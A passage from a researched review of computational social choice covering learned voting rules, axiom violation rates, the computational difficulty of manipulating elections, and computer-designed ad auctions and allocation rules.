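| Borda | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Kemeny (up to 10 candidates) | 0.94 | – |
| Copeland | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Maximin | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Instant-runoff | – | 0.49 |

Voting rules that add up points are easy for a learned model to imitate, but instant-runoff voting is hard to imitate, perhaps because one ballot can change who drops out first and so change the rounds that follow.

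### What high accuracy can hide

An axiom applies to every profile, whereas accuracy is an average over the elections tested. A test on 1,000 random elections has a 37 per cent chance of missing a fault that affects one election in 1,000.

Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2024), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, tested whether neural networks trained to imitate the plurality, Borda and Copeland rules also satisfied the axioms those rules satisfy. All three rules are neutral, meaning that if every voter swaps *a* and *b* on the ballot, *a* and *b* also swap places in the result. The test relabelled the candidates in each profile (a set of ballots) in 50 random ways and recorded a violation if any of the 50 results did not change accordingly. One network returned plurality's exact result in 95.4 per cent of elections but violated neutrality in 19.5 per cent of profiles. Two of the three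 kinds of network also violated anonymity, so the result could depend on the order of the ballots.

Part of the gap arises because the test is strict, with one mismatch in 50 enough to fail. But if the network's errors were scattered at random, an error rate of 4.6 per cent would produce a mismatch in about nine profiles out of ten. The actual figure is much lower, which suggests that the errors cluster in certain elections, probably close ones, where voters would care most about equal treatment.

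Hornischer and Terzopoulou tried adding relabelled copies of elections to the training data. This reduced the number of genuine examples needed, but helped no more than adding the same number of new elections. Building the symmetry into the calculation works better. With five candidates, a program can run the network on all 120 relabellings and average the results, which makes the rule exactly neutral. Li and colleagues represent an election as a graph that links every voter to every candidate. Their network applies the same operations to each link and never uses names, so it is neutral and anonymous in every election.

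### Electing the candidate who does the most good

A ranking does not show how strongly a voter feels, but a designer who knows how utilities are distributed can estimate this from the ranking. If the goal is to maximize total welfare and the distribution treats candidates alike, the best rule is a scoring rule in which the points for each place equal the average utility that voters attach to the candidate they put there.

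For example, suppose each voter divides one unit of utility among three candidates, and every division is equally likely. The favourite then gets 11/18 on average, the second choice 5/18 and the last 2/18. Subtracting 2/18 from each and rescaling gives 3, 1 and 0 points, compared with Borda's 2, 1 and 0. In the election with five ballots *a-b-c* and three *b-c-a*, Borda elects *b* by 11 points to 10, while the better 3-1-0 rule elects *a* by 15 to 14.

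Anil and Bao trained networks to find the best candidate from rankings alone, using simulated voters whose utilities the training program knew. They used total welfare and an egalitarian measure that also considers how evenly utility is spread. The table shows how often each rule elected the best candidate when all divisions of utility were equally likely.

| Rule | Total welfare | Egalitarian measure |
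|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Copeland | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Borda | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Best scoring rule for total welfare | 0.65 | – |
| Best network | 0.69 | 0.66 |

The network's lead over the best scoring rule does not mean it produces more welfare. The scoring rule maximises average welfare, so it may pass over a candidate who is slightly more likely to be the best but would be a much worse choice if not. Networks are more useful for the egalitarian measure, for which nobody had derived the best rule.

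Anil and Bao trained their network with the same penalty for every wrong winner. Li and colleagues instead based the penalty on the welfare lost, so a near-best winner drew only a small penalty. When the network's input was only rankings, this raised welfare on all three measures they tried: the sum of utilities, their product, and the utility of the worst-off voter.

These results assume honest ballots. Li and colleagues also trained a second network to write false ballots for about a fifth of the voters, to raise each one's own utility, while the first network adapted to them. The adapted rule lost less welfare to strategic voting when these voters knew either only their own preferences or everybody's. It was not reliably robust when they were told who would win if everyone voted honestly. Gibbard's theorem implies that no such training can remove strategic voting altogether.

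### Training on the axioms themselves

Hornischer and Terzopoulou also trained networks without showing them any existing rule, by turning each axiom into a penalty. For example, the Condorcet penalty is zero if an election has no Condorcet winner, and otherwise grows with the distance between the network's output and a result in which the Condorcet winner wins alone. By Arrow's theorem, the penalties cannot all reach zero, so the goal of training is the best compromise.

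The most successful network averages over the voters and over all relabellings of the candidates, so it is anonymous and neutral by construction. It was trained with only three penalties, for electing nobody, for passing over a Condorcet winner, and for electing a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival. The table gives the percentage of simulated elections in which each rule satisfied an axiom, counting only elections to which the axiom applies. It leaves out anonymity, neutrality and never electing a unanimously inferior candidate, on which all the rules shown score 100. Stable Voting is closely related to Simple Stable Voting, the rule in the conjecture that a SAT solver refuted.

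| Rule | Condorcet winner | Independence | Average of all five axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 80.2 | 28.5 | 81.8 |
| Copeland | 100 | 28.0 | 85.6 |
| Borda | 95.5 | 37.2 | 86.5 |
| Network | 96.8 | 41.2 | 87.6 |
| Stable Voting | 100 | 43.0 | 88.6 |

The network beat the classic rules but not the best recent one. It disagreed with each known rule in about 9 per cent of elections or more, so it is not a copy of any of them. Hornischer and Terzopoulou take the narrow margins as a sign that existing rules may already be close to the best possible.

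### Violation rates for committees

In *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025) evaluate rules for committee elections by their axiom violation rate, which is the share of axioms a rule breaks, averaged over many elections. They chose 13 axioms that can be checked from one profile and the committee elected there. With at most seven candidates, each election had at most 35 possible committees, so a program could try them all and find the one that broke the fewest axioms. They trained neural networks to predict that committee, using simulated elections with 50 voters from 16 models of voter preferences.

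The network's violation rate was 0.017, compared with 0.021 for electing the candidates with the highest Borda scores. The lowest possible rate was 0.009. Multiplying these rates by 13 gives the average number of axioms broken per election. The next table uses the rates for single axioms to show the number broken in 100 elections with seven candidates, and lists the Condorcet axiom separately. This axiom requires a rule to elect a Condorcet committee, in which every member beats every outsider head to head, if one exists.

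| Rule | All 13 axioms | Condorcet committee | The other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible | 11.5 | 3.6 | 7.9 |
| Network | 22.1 | 1.5 | 20.6 |
| Borda | 27.6 | 12.5 | 15.1 |
| Most approvals | 50.4 | 25.4 | 25.0 |
| Single transferable vote | 63.0 | 44.2 | 18.8 |
| Random committee | 307.8 | 84.5 | 223.3 |

The network still breaks almost twice as many axioms as necessary, and its lead over Borda comes entirely from the Condorcet committee axiom. On the other 12 axioms, both Borda and the single transferable vote do better than the network. A network trained on those 12 alone might well beat them, but the comparison shows that the ranking of rules depends heavily on which axioms are included. The single transferable vote is meant to give minorities seats, and a Condorcet committee may give them none, so whether to count that axiom against it depends on what the committee is for.

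Six of the 13 axioms imply the rest, but a network trained on only those six violated axioms more often than one trained on all 13 (a rate of 0.069 against 0.028). The weaker axioms probably help training in elections where no committee can satisfy the stronger ones.

### Which elections should count?

Whether a learned rule beats the known ones can depend on the elections used to test it. On average over five rounds of testing, Hornischer and Terzopoulou's network outperformed every known rule when all rankings were equally likely or when voters and candidates were points on a plane. It did not when voters' rankings were scattered around a common one or when voters tended to copy earlier ballots.

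Tests on real rankings have given mixed results. When Caiata and colleagues applied networks trained on simulated voters to rankings collected from people, the violation rate was 0.102, a third of the rate for random committees but several times the rate in their simulations. Anil and Bao's imitations of voting rules were more accurate on real rankings of sushi, films and puzzles than on simulated ones, and matched the original rule at least 96 per cent of the time. The real rankings probably produce clearer winners, on whom most rules agree, so high accuracy on them is only weak evidence of accuracy in close elections.

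Procaccia and colleagues let the designer choose the distribution of elections, and so concentrate on typical ones. This suits a film recommendation service, which sees thousands of similar cases, better than a constitution, because parties and voters change their behaviour in response to the rule.

### Is breaking an axiom rarely good enough?

An axiom must hold in every case, so a rule that violates it only rarely still doesn't satisfy it. Caiata and colleagues argue that the usual yes-or-no test of whether a rule satisfies an axiom hides useful differences between rules. The Borda count, for example, doesn't guarantee that large groups of like-minded voters are represented, as the axioms of justified representation require, but in their simulations it almost never violated those axioms. When no rule can satisfy a set of axioms together, every rule must sometimes violate at least one, so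 a lower violation rate is an improvement.

That defence is weaker for axioms that a rule could meet in full. A rule that treats two candidates unequally in one election in 1,000 is unfair for no good reason, and so is one that sometimes passes over a Condorcet winner. Li and colleagues point out that a designer can guarantee that Condorcet winners are elected by letting the network choose only from the smallest group of candidates who beat everyone outside it. They train for monotonicity, under which extra support never hurts a candidate, by using a penalty, which doesn't guarantee that the rule will be monotonic. An and Du (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that such soft constraints "may fail silently", and they list certifying learned rules among the field's open problems.

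Averages are least informative about strategic voting, and average regret in neural auctions has the same weakness. The 13 axioms in the committee study do not include strategyproofness, which compares a rule's outcomes across different preference profiles.

### Can a rule that nobody can explain be legitimate?

Hornischer and Terzopoulou give an example in which their network disagrees with every known rule they tested. Eight voters rank five candidates:

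*a-b-e-d-c*, *e-b-d-a-c*, *d-b-c-e-a*, *a-c-b-e-d*, *e-b-c-a-d*, *b-a-e-c-d*, *e-a-c-d-b*, *a-b-d-e-c*

| Winner | Elected by |
|---|---|
| a | the network |
| b | Borda, Copeland, Stable Voting |
| a and b, tied | Kemeny |
| a and e, tied | plurality |
| e | instant-runoff with a tie-break |

Candidates *a* and *b* tie head to head, and *b* leads by 21 Borda points to 20. The network elects every candidate who scores more than 0.5, and it gives *a* 0.51 and *b* 0.49, so only *a* wins. If a supporter of *b* asked why *a* won, the only answer would be the network's 45,585 adjustable numbers. The Kemeny rule can take a computer a long time to apply, but its goal is easy to understand.

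One argument for the network's rule is that it treats all voters and candidates alike and follows the other axioms about as often as the best known rules. This is a reason to adopt the rule before an election, but it doesn't explain to the losing side why they lost a particular election, and a public vote has to persuade the losers in particular.

A designer could avoid the problem by using the network only to explore, then looking for a rule that people can read. Hornischer and Terzopoulou suggest extracting a logical description from a trained network, but have not done so. Caiata and colleagues searched directly for better scoring rules, starting from Borda and making small random changes to the points. With seven candidates, the search cut the violation rate by 12 to 20 per cent for five of the six committee sizes and left it unchanged for committees of two. The resulting rules can be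 applied by hand, since they give high points to as many top places as there are seats and far fewer to the places below.

A language model can also write the rule as a program, as Liu and colleagues had one do for single-item auctions. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (Thach, Sha and Chan, 2026) applies this approach to participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how a city should spend a fixed sum on local projects. Existing rules either maximise total welfare and neglect minorities, or protect minorities but achieve much less welfare. The method of equal shares, a leading rule that protects minorities, often leaves part of the budget unspent. The paper's system, LLMRule, uses the same kind of search as Liu and colleagues' and scores each program by the total welfare it achieves minus a penalty for unfairness.

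The penalty relies on a strict idea of what groups deserve. Suppose 1,000 residents share a budget of 100,000, and 200 of them all approve a playground for 12,000 and a cycle path for 8,000. Their 20,000 share of the budget would pay for both, so each of the 200 should get at least two projects they approve. It isn't always possible to achieve this for every group, so the program measures how close each allocation comes. There are too many groups of residents to check them all, but Thach and colleagues proved that for each set of projects it is enough to check everyone who approves all of them. With 20 projects, this takes about a million checks, however many people vote.

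Researchers tested the programs on more than 600 real votes from the United States, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands. The programs generally achieved higher welfare than existing proportional rules and were similarly fair. A resident with some training can read such a program and follow how it reached a result. But the programs' fairness has only been measured on past votes, whereas the method of equal shares has been proven to respect certain groups in every election.

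## Does the difficulty of computing a manipulation protect elections?

Learned voting rules, like familiar ones, are open to strategic voting, but the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that, for some combination of voters' preferences, a voter can gain by casting a false ballot. The voter still has to find that ballot, and with 15 candidates there are about 1.3 trillion possible rankings.

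Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed using the difficulty of computing a manipulation to protect elections. They wanted voting rules that are "easy to use but hard to abuse", so that officials could find the winner quickly but a manipulator would face an impractically long search. They assumed that the manipulator knows every other ballot, because a safeguard should work even then.

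### A shortcut that defeats most familiar rules

Under most well-known rules, a manipulation is easy to compute, because a voter can build the ballot from the top down. She gives first place to the candidate she wants to elect. She then fills each lower place with any remaining candidate who would not overtake her favourite from that position. If every remaining candidate would, she gives up.

In the first section's Borda election, the other two ballots give *b* 6 points, *a* 4, *c* 2 and *d* none. Voter 3 puts *a* first, which brings it to 7. The two points for second place would take *b* to 8, ahead of *a*, but *c* only to 4, so voter 3 puts *c* second. One point for third place would tie *b* with *a*, so *d* goes third and *b* last. This gives *a-c-d-b*, the same ballot that buried *b* in the first section.

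Bartholdi and colleagues proved that this method always finds a ballot that works if one exists, provided that each candidate's score depends only on which candidates the voter ranks below them, and never falls when candidates are added to that group. Suppose the method gets stuck although some other ballot would work. Let *u* be the unplaced candidate that the working ballot ranks highest. On that ballot, *u* is above all the other unplaced candidates, and perhaps above some placed ones. If the method put *u* in the next free place, *u* would be above only the other unplaced candidates, so its score would be no higher than on the working ballot. The favourite is already first, so its score would be no lower. Since *u* does not overtake the favourite on the working ballot, it would not do so from the next free place either, so the method could have placed *u* there and was not stuck.

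Plurality, the Borda count, maximin and the Copeland rule all meet the condition. With 15 candidates, the voter needs at most 225 score calculations.

### Rules that resist the shortcut

Bartholdi and colleagues found a resistant voting rule in chess. The Copeland rule often produces ties, which chess federations broke by adding up the scores of the opponents each tied player had beaten. Under this tie-break, ranking *x* above *y* also helps every candidate who beats *x*, so the voter can no longer decide each place on the ballot separately.

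They proved that finding a winning ballot under this rule is NP-complete by encoding a logical formula as an election. Each variable becomes two candidates, *x* and not-*x*, whose head-to-head contest is tied until the manipulator votes, so she decides it. Each clause, such as "*x* or not-*y* or *z*", becomes a rival who is three tie-break points behind her favourite and has beaten the candidates *x*, not-*y* and *z*. The rival catches up only if all three win their contests. To make her favourite the sole winner, she must therefore make at least one of the three lose in every clause. If a loss stands for "true", she has to find values that satisfy the whole formula, and 40 variables have about a trillion possible combinations of values.

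In 1991 Bartholdi and James Orlin proved that manipulating instant-runoff voting, the single-seat form of the single transferable vote, is also NP-complete. Their result matters more than the chess result because the difficulty comes from the rounds of elimination rather than from a tie-break.

The shortcut works on the Borda count when one voter manipulates alone, but two voters who coordinate face a harder problem. Suppose the honest ballots are *c-a-b-d* and *b-c-a-d*, so *a* has 3 points, *b* has 4, *c* has 5 and *d* has none. Two more voters want to elect *d*, and ties are broken in their favor. If both rank *d* first, it gets 6 points, so they can give *a* at most 3 more points, *b* at most 2 and *c* at most 1. But each of their ballots must also give 2, 1 and 0 points to the three rivals, which makes 6 in total, so they have to meet all three limits exactly. The ballots *d-b-a-c* and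 *d-a-c-b* do this. If the first voter instead ranks the rivals from weakest to strongest, *d-a-b-c*, all three rivals have 5 points, and the second voter must raise one of them to 7, so *d* loses.

With more candidates, two manipulators under the Borda rule must find two orderings of the same numbers that add up to prescribed totals, which is an NP-complete problem. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011) used that problem in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* to prove that manipulation by two voters is NP-complete. Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger independently proved in *Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation under the Borda Rule Is NP-Hard* that it is hard even when only three other people vote.

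### Adding difficulty on purpose

Conitzer and Sandholm's *Universal Voting Protocol Tweaks to Make Manipulation Hard* (2003) shows how adding a preliminary round can make an easily manipulated voting rule hard to manipulate. Candidates are paired, and the loser of each pair's majority vote drops out. The original rule then chooses among the survivors, using the same ballots. A Condorcet winner always survives the preliminary round. How hard manipulation becomes depends on when officials draw up the pairings.

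| Pairings drawn | Manipulation is at least as hard as | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| Before the vote | deciding whether a formula can be satisfied | NP |
| At random after the vote | counting all the solutions to such a problem | #P |
| At random in stages, while voters reveal their preferences | planning the best moves in a long game against chance | PSPACE |

These results hold for plurality, Borda, maximin and instant-runoff voting. The proof for plurality with pairings announced in advance turns a formula with ten clauses into an election in which the manipulator's favourite has 42 first places and each clause has a candidate with 40. The round pairs *x* against not-*x*, and the manipulator's ballot decides which survives. For each clause, another four ballots rank the candidates for its literals first and the clause's candidate next. If all of those literals drop out, the four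 ballots pass to the clause's candidate, who then has 44 first places and beats the manipulator's favourite. So for her favourite to win, she must choose survivors that satisfy every clause.

The hardness in the second row protects elections less than its name suggests. In the elections that Conitzer and Sandholm constructed to prove it, no ballot changes the favourite's chances, and the hard part is calculating those chances exactly. A manipulator can usually estimate the favourite's chances to within one percentage point by simulating 10,000 random pairings. A false ballot whose benefit is too small to show up in these simulations is hardly worth casting.

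### Hard cases and typical cases

NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, and the elections in which a manipulation is hard to compute may never occur. Bartholdi and colleagues conceded this, and also that good rules of thumb for manipulators would weaken their idea. They replied that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is a worst-case result too, and that NP-hard problems had proved difficult in practice. That practical experience has changed since 1989, as the SAT solvers used to prove the newer impossibility theorems show.

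The results for a single voter also need many candidates, because with only five a computer can try all 120 ballots. Manipulation can still be hard to compute with three candidates if voters of unequal weight, such as shareholders, act together. Under the veto rule, each voter rejects one candidate, and the one with the fewest rejections wins. If a coalition's favourite has 10 rejections, the two rivals have none, and the coalition's votes weigh 20 in total, its members must split into two groups that weigh exactly 10 each. With many members and large, irregular weights, finding such a split is an NP-complete problem.

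Rules of thumb work well on most such puzzles. Davies and colleagues treated the Borda problem as one of packing points into the gaps between the rivals' scores and the favourite's. At each step, their best method picks the rival with the most room per remaining ballot and gives it the largest number of points that fits. In about 99 per cent of some 32,500 random elections, with up to 128 candidates, the method found the smallest coalition that could succeed. It did equally well when voters tended to copy one another. In experiments with instant-runoff voting, a program could nearly always find a single voter's manipulation quickly or prove that there was none.

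Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, explained why such attempts keep succeeding. They gave a method that works with any voting rule:

1. The manipulators cast arbitrary ballots in a trial count and note the winner, *a*.
2. For each other candidate *b*, they repeat the count with ballots that rank *b* first and *a* last.
3. If anyone other than *a* wins, they know a second candidate whom they can elect, and how.

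With 15 candidates, this method takes at most 15 counts. It finds every candidate the manipulators can elect if two conditions hold. There must be exactly two such candidates, and the rule must be weakly monotone in that election, meaning that if the manipulators can elect *b*, ranking *b* first and *a* last does not elect *a*. When the method tries the right *b*, the winner therefore cannot be *a* and must be *b*. If 95 per cent of the manipulable elections meet both conditions, manipulation is easy in at least 95 per cent of them.

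Both conditions are hard to avoid. A rule that often violates monotonicity no longer treats a high place on a ballot as support. Conitzer and Sandholm mention a rule that counts a ballot only if part of it encodes the solution to a hard factoring problem. This rule is difficult to manipulate, but nobody would adopt it. The other condition usually holds in manipulable elections because a few votes can rarely swing a large election between two candidates, and far more rarely among three. In simulations with three candidates and moderately similar voters, the share of manipulable elections that met both conditions approached 100 per cent for every common rule as the electorate grew. When ballots were completely random, it still exceeded 70 per cent in large electorates.

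A designer might make manipulation harder by choosing a rule whose winner is hard to compute, so that a manipulator's trial counts take too long. Dickey, Psomas and Terzoglou (2026) proved in *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* that Stable Voting is such a rule, and in practice programs can handle only about 25 to 30 candidates. But officials also have to count the votes, and a manipulator with the same software needs only one count per candidate.

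### How often does a random lie succeed?

The 2006 result depends on conditions that a rule might not meet. Other work proves a quantitative version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, showing that manipulable profiles cannot be too rare when every ranking is equally likely for every voter. Let ε be the smallest share of profiles whose winner would have to change to turn the rule into a dictatorship or another strategyproof rule (the exact definition varies a little), *n* the number of voters and *k* the number of candidates.

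*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) largely follows Gibbard's original proof. If random lies seldom succeed, the choice between *a* and *b* depends little on where voters place *c*. The rule then yields pairwise comparisons that rarely form a cycle, and a quantitative version of Arrow's theorem implies that such comparisons are close to either a dictatorship or a ranking that always puts one candidate first or last. *The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) extended the result to four or more candidates for neutral rules, and *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) removed that restriction.

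| Result | Rules | What is at least this likely | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | any, *k* = 3 | a random voter gains from a random ballot | *C* · ε⁶ / *n* |
| Isaksson and colleagues | neutral, *k* ≥ 4 | somebody can gain at a random profile | ε² / (10⁴ · *n*³ · *k*³⁰) |
| Mossel and Rácz | any, *k* ≥ 3 | somebody can gain at a random profile | ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ · *n*⁶⁷ · *k*¹⁶⁶) |

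Here *C* is an extremely small constant. All three bounds are polynomial, so the chance of manipulation cannot shrink exponentially as the election grows. Isaksson and colleagues also proved that shuffling four neighbouring candidates on a random voter's ballot helps that voter with at least inverse polynomial probability. So even when there are many candidates, someone who can run the count can look for such a lie by trial and error, without strategic insight.

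The bounds guarantee almost nothing. For 100 voters, four candidates and ε = 0.1, the second bound is about 10⁻³⁰, roughly the chance of tossing 100 heads in a row, and the third is about 10⁻²⁸⁸. Mossel and Rácz write that their bounds are not tight and that they did not try to optimise them. True frequencies can be far higher, though they also fall as the number of voters grows. Under plurality, the share of profiles at which a given voter can gain by manipulating shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*n*, so this upper limit is 200 times lower for a million voters than for 25.

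Friedgut and colleagues give further reasons why computational difficulty might still protect elections despite these results. Real votes are not uniformly random, and for any rule one can construct a distribution that contains only profiles where no voter can gain by lying. Also, only a small minority of voters might have a successful lie that they could find efficiently.

### Networks that learn to manipulate

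These theorems assume the manipulator sees every ballot, which real voters seldom do. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested how well a program can learn to manipulate from the kind of information a poll might provide. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes on eight voting rules, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates. Each network received one voter's utilities and a summary of everybody's honest ballots, and output a ranking for that voter to submit. Its score was the voter's average gain over honest voting, as a share of the difference in utility between the voter's best and worst candidates.

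In two of the three models of voters' preferences, large enough networks learned to gain by manipulating all eight rules when given only the winner of each head-to-head contest. Adding the exact margins greatly improved their results only against Borda and Black's rule, which uses Borda when there is no Condorcet winner. First-place totals were enough to manipulate plurality, but with six candidates they were almost useless against the other rules.

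Borda was among the easiest rules to manipulate, and even small networks learned to do so. Maximin and Split Cycle were the most resistant overall. When voters and candidates were points on a plane, even the best networks could not profit from manipulating either rule. Instant-runoff voting also resisted manipulation well, although a voter with full information could gain more under it than under some other rules. Under instant-runoff voting, a network told only who would win an honest vote still captured 30 to 40 per cent of what a fully informed voter could gain, but the same information was worth little or nothing under maximin and Split Cycle.

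Computational hardness did not predict which rules the networks could manipulate. Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores, is NP-hard to manipulate when there are many candidates, yet the networks learned to profit from manipulating it in the same two models. Maximin, which the 1989 shortcut can manipulate, was one of the most resistant rules. With six candidates there are only 720 possible ballots, so a voter who knew everyone else's ballot could test every option. The networks were limited by missing information and by how few opportunities there were to manipulate. The number of voters also mattered. Stable Voting was barely manipulable with 11 voters but more so with 10, because an even number allows head-to-head ties.

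The study covers one manipulator among honest voters, not several people strategising at once. Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, simulated elections in which groups of voters could coordinate. Of the eight rules he tested, instant-runoff voting was the least vulnerable, and Borda, approval and score voting were among the most vulnerable. Both studies give a designer who fears strategic voting a reason to avoid Borda, but the choice between maximin and instant-runoff may depend on whether the threat comes from individuals or organised groups.

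A computational barrier also stops people who work out their ballots by hand, but not those who use a program. It is most useful in elections with dozens of candidates, where voters know little about one another's ballots. It does not prevent the simplest manipulations, such as Nader supporters voting for Gore in 2000, which required only an opinion poll.

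## Have computer-designed rules been used in practice?

Curry and colleagues wrote in a March 2025 survey that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet used very general automated design to deploy an important mechanism. No public election is known to use a rule designed this way either. But in online advertising, computers now set parts of auction rules that are applied billions of times, and on some Chinese platforms neural networks help decide which ads appear and what advertisers pay.

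### One number in an ad auction

The reserve price, the lowest bid the seller will accept, is the easiest part of an auction to hand over to a computer. In *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2009) used the theory of optimal auctions to set new reserve prices for a randomly chosen group of Yahoo's search advertising auctions and left the rest at the old level of 10 cents. Revenue rose substantially. *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* reports another field experiment, in which reserve prices raised a large publisher's revenue by 35 per cent compared with having none, though a seller who already sets sensible reserve prices by hand has less to gain.

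Curry and colleagues cite Yahoo's display advertising as a case where tuning a single parameter was worth millions of dollars. Yahoo sells this space in first-price auctions, where a reserve price can change what people bid. Suppose one bidder values a space at $3 and her only rival values it at $1. She expects little competition and bids $2. If the seller announces a reserve price of $2.50, she does best to raise her bid to $2.50. But if she valued the space at only $2.40, the seller would lose the sale at that reserve price.

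*Optimizing Floors in First Price Auctions* (Alcobendas, Diaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that balances these two effects. Every day it chooses two reserve prices for each position on a page, one for ordinary bidders and one for other exchanges that pass on their own customers' bids. People chose the other rules, including the first-price format and the practice of offering unsold space to Google's exchange. Large bidders required that Yahoo not use the same day's bids to set reserve prices, and that it set the same reserve price for all bidders of the same kind. To learn how bids respond to reserve prices, Yahoo sets them at random on 1 per cent of its traffic.

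Revenue in the third quarter of 2022 was 1.27 per cent higher than with reserve prices set by hand. Yahoo's own exchange sold 13.9 per cent fewer ads at prices 16.6 per cent higher, so its revenue rose by only 0.4 per cent. The published percentages imply that about two thirds of the total gain came from the extra space sold through Google. The test could not show whether higher prices would eventually drive advertisers away.

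### Neural auctions on shopping sites

Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, used a neural network to rank advertisers. Such sites usually sell ad slots through a generalised second-price auction, which multiplies each bid per click by the predicted chance of a click and ranks the ads by the result. Each winner pays the lowest bid that would have kept its slot. If advertiser A bids 2 with a 5 per cent chance of a click, and advertiser B bids 3 with a 3 per cent chance, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.09. A gets the better slot and pays 1.80 per click, because 1.80 × 0.05 equals B's score of 0.09.

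Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Auction*, replaced this formula with a neural network that also uses information about the competing ads and how likely viewers are to buy. They built the network so that a higher bid never lowers an ad's score, and kept the ranking by score and the payment rule. They chose this framework because it is easy to explain and deploy, whereas they considered the VCG and Myerson auctions too complex to explain to advertisers.

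A two-week test on 1 per cent of Taobao's traffic covered about a billion auctions. In a test of nearly two months, the network raised revenue per thousand ads shown by 5.7 per cent, clicks by 18.9 per cent and the value of goods sold by 14.5 per cent compared with the standard auction. Taobao then adopted the network.

Its successors let neural networks determine more of the rule. *Contextual Generative Auction with Permutation-level Externalities for Online Advertising* (2024) lets a network choose the whole sequence of ads, because a viewer's interest in one ad depends on the others nearby. Another network sets the payments, and its training penalises regret, as RegretNet's does. *NGA* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to the ordinary listings that surround the ads at the delivery company Meituan. The table gives each design's revenue gain in live tests and an estimate,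 from Meituan's data, of how much advertisers could gain by misreporting, relative to what honest bidding earns them.

| Auction | What the computer learned | Revenue gain in live test | Gain from misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price with a fixed formula | nothing | – | 11.4% |
| Taobao, 2021 | the ranking score | 5.7% over a fixed formula | 8.5% |
| Taobao, 2023 test | the order of ads, and payments | 3.2% over the 2021 design | 3.8% |
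| Meituan, 2025 test | the order of ads and listings, and payments | 1.9% over a version of the 2023 design | 2.9% |

None of these auctions is strategyproof in the sense used so far, but each newer one leaves less to gain from misreporting than the one before. How much this matters depends on what advertisers want. Suppose a click is worth 10 to an advertiser, the top slot brings 100 clicks and the next one 80, and two rivals with equally attractive ads bid 8 and 2. If she bids 10, she gets the top slot, pays 8 per click and gains 200. If she bids 5, she gets the second slot, pays 2 per click and gains 640, so she will underbid if she wants the most profit. But Liu, Yu and colleagues observed that Taobao's advertisers mostly try to get as many clicks or sales as they can within a price limit. Such an advertiser prefers the top slot at 8, so for her the standard auction is already strategyproof.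 Under the 2021 network, advertisers of this kind could cut their payments by only 0.042 per cent on average by misreporting without losing their slot.

The companies' own researchers ran these tests. A test on 1 or 2 per cent of traffic probably reveals little about strategic bidding, because an advertiser who makes the same bid everywhere has little reason to change it when only a few auctions use a new rule.

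The survey's judgement needs qualifying, though. According to Zheng and colleagues, the auction in use at Meituan in 2025 was a version of the design that learns both the order and the payments. People still chose the objective, limited where ads may appear, and required that nobody pay more than their bid. Designs meant to ensure truthful bidding have had less practical use. *Deep Automated Mechanism Design for Integrating Ad Auction and Allocation in Feed* (2024) describes an incentive-compatible design that did well in live tests on Meituan's retail delivery platform, but it places only one ad at a time. *DiffAuction* (2026) trains an affine maximiser to sell places in generated images. In simulations, it earned 4 to 5 per cent more than a baseline adapted from Myerson's auction when advertisers' values were correlated, and about 51 per cent more when they were independent.

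### Computers that apply a rule written by people

Sandholm also founded a company, CombineNet, which ran purchasing auctions for large firms. Suppliers could offer discounts on combinations of contracts, and the software found the cheapest set of offers that met the buyer's conditions. For example, if supplier A asks 10 for either of two delivery routes and 16 for both, while supplier B asks 9 for each, the cheapest choice is A for both routes, at 16. If the buyer insists on two different suppliers, the best price is 19, so the buyer learns that this condition costs 3. Sandholm reported in 2007 that the company had handled $35 billion of purchasing and saved its customers $4.4 billion. However, people had written the auction rule, and the computer only chose the winners. Winners were generally paid what they had bid, so the auctions were not strategyproof.

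Kidney exchange uses computers in the same way. Many patients have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney but is not a medical match. Two such pairs can swap donors, and three can form a ring. Suppose pair 2 could either swap with pair 1 or form a ring with pairs 3 and 4. If the goal is the most transplants, the program chooses the ring, which gives three patients a kidney instead of two. If a committee has given patient 1 three points because she is hard to match and everyone else one point, the program chooses the swap, by 4 points to 3. In larger pools, only a computer can find the best combination, but the committee's points determine which combination is best. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have experimented with surveys as a source of such priorities.

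### A rule trained to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues had a computer design a rule for sharing money and asked people to vote on it. In each round of their game, one of the four players receives ten coins and the other three each receive the same amount, between two and ten. The players decide how many coins to pay into a common fund. The fund grows, and a rule divides it among them.

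The table compares three hand-designed rules in a round where the poorer players have two coins each. The players pay in a total of 8 coins, and the fund grows by 60 per cent to 12.8.

| Player | Coins | Pays in | Equal shares | In proportion to coins paid in | In proportion to the fraction of own coins paid in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 10 | 5 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Poor 1 | 2 | 2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
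| Poor 2 | 2 | 1 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Poor 3 | 2 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |

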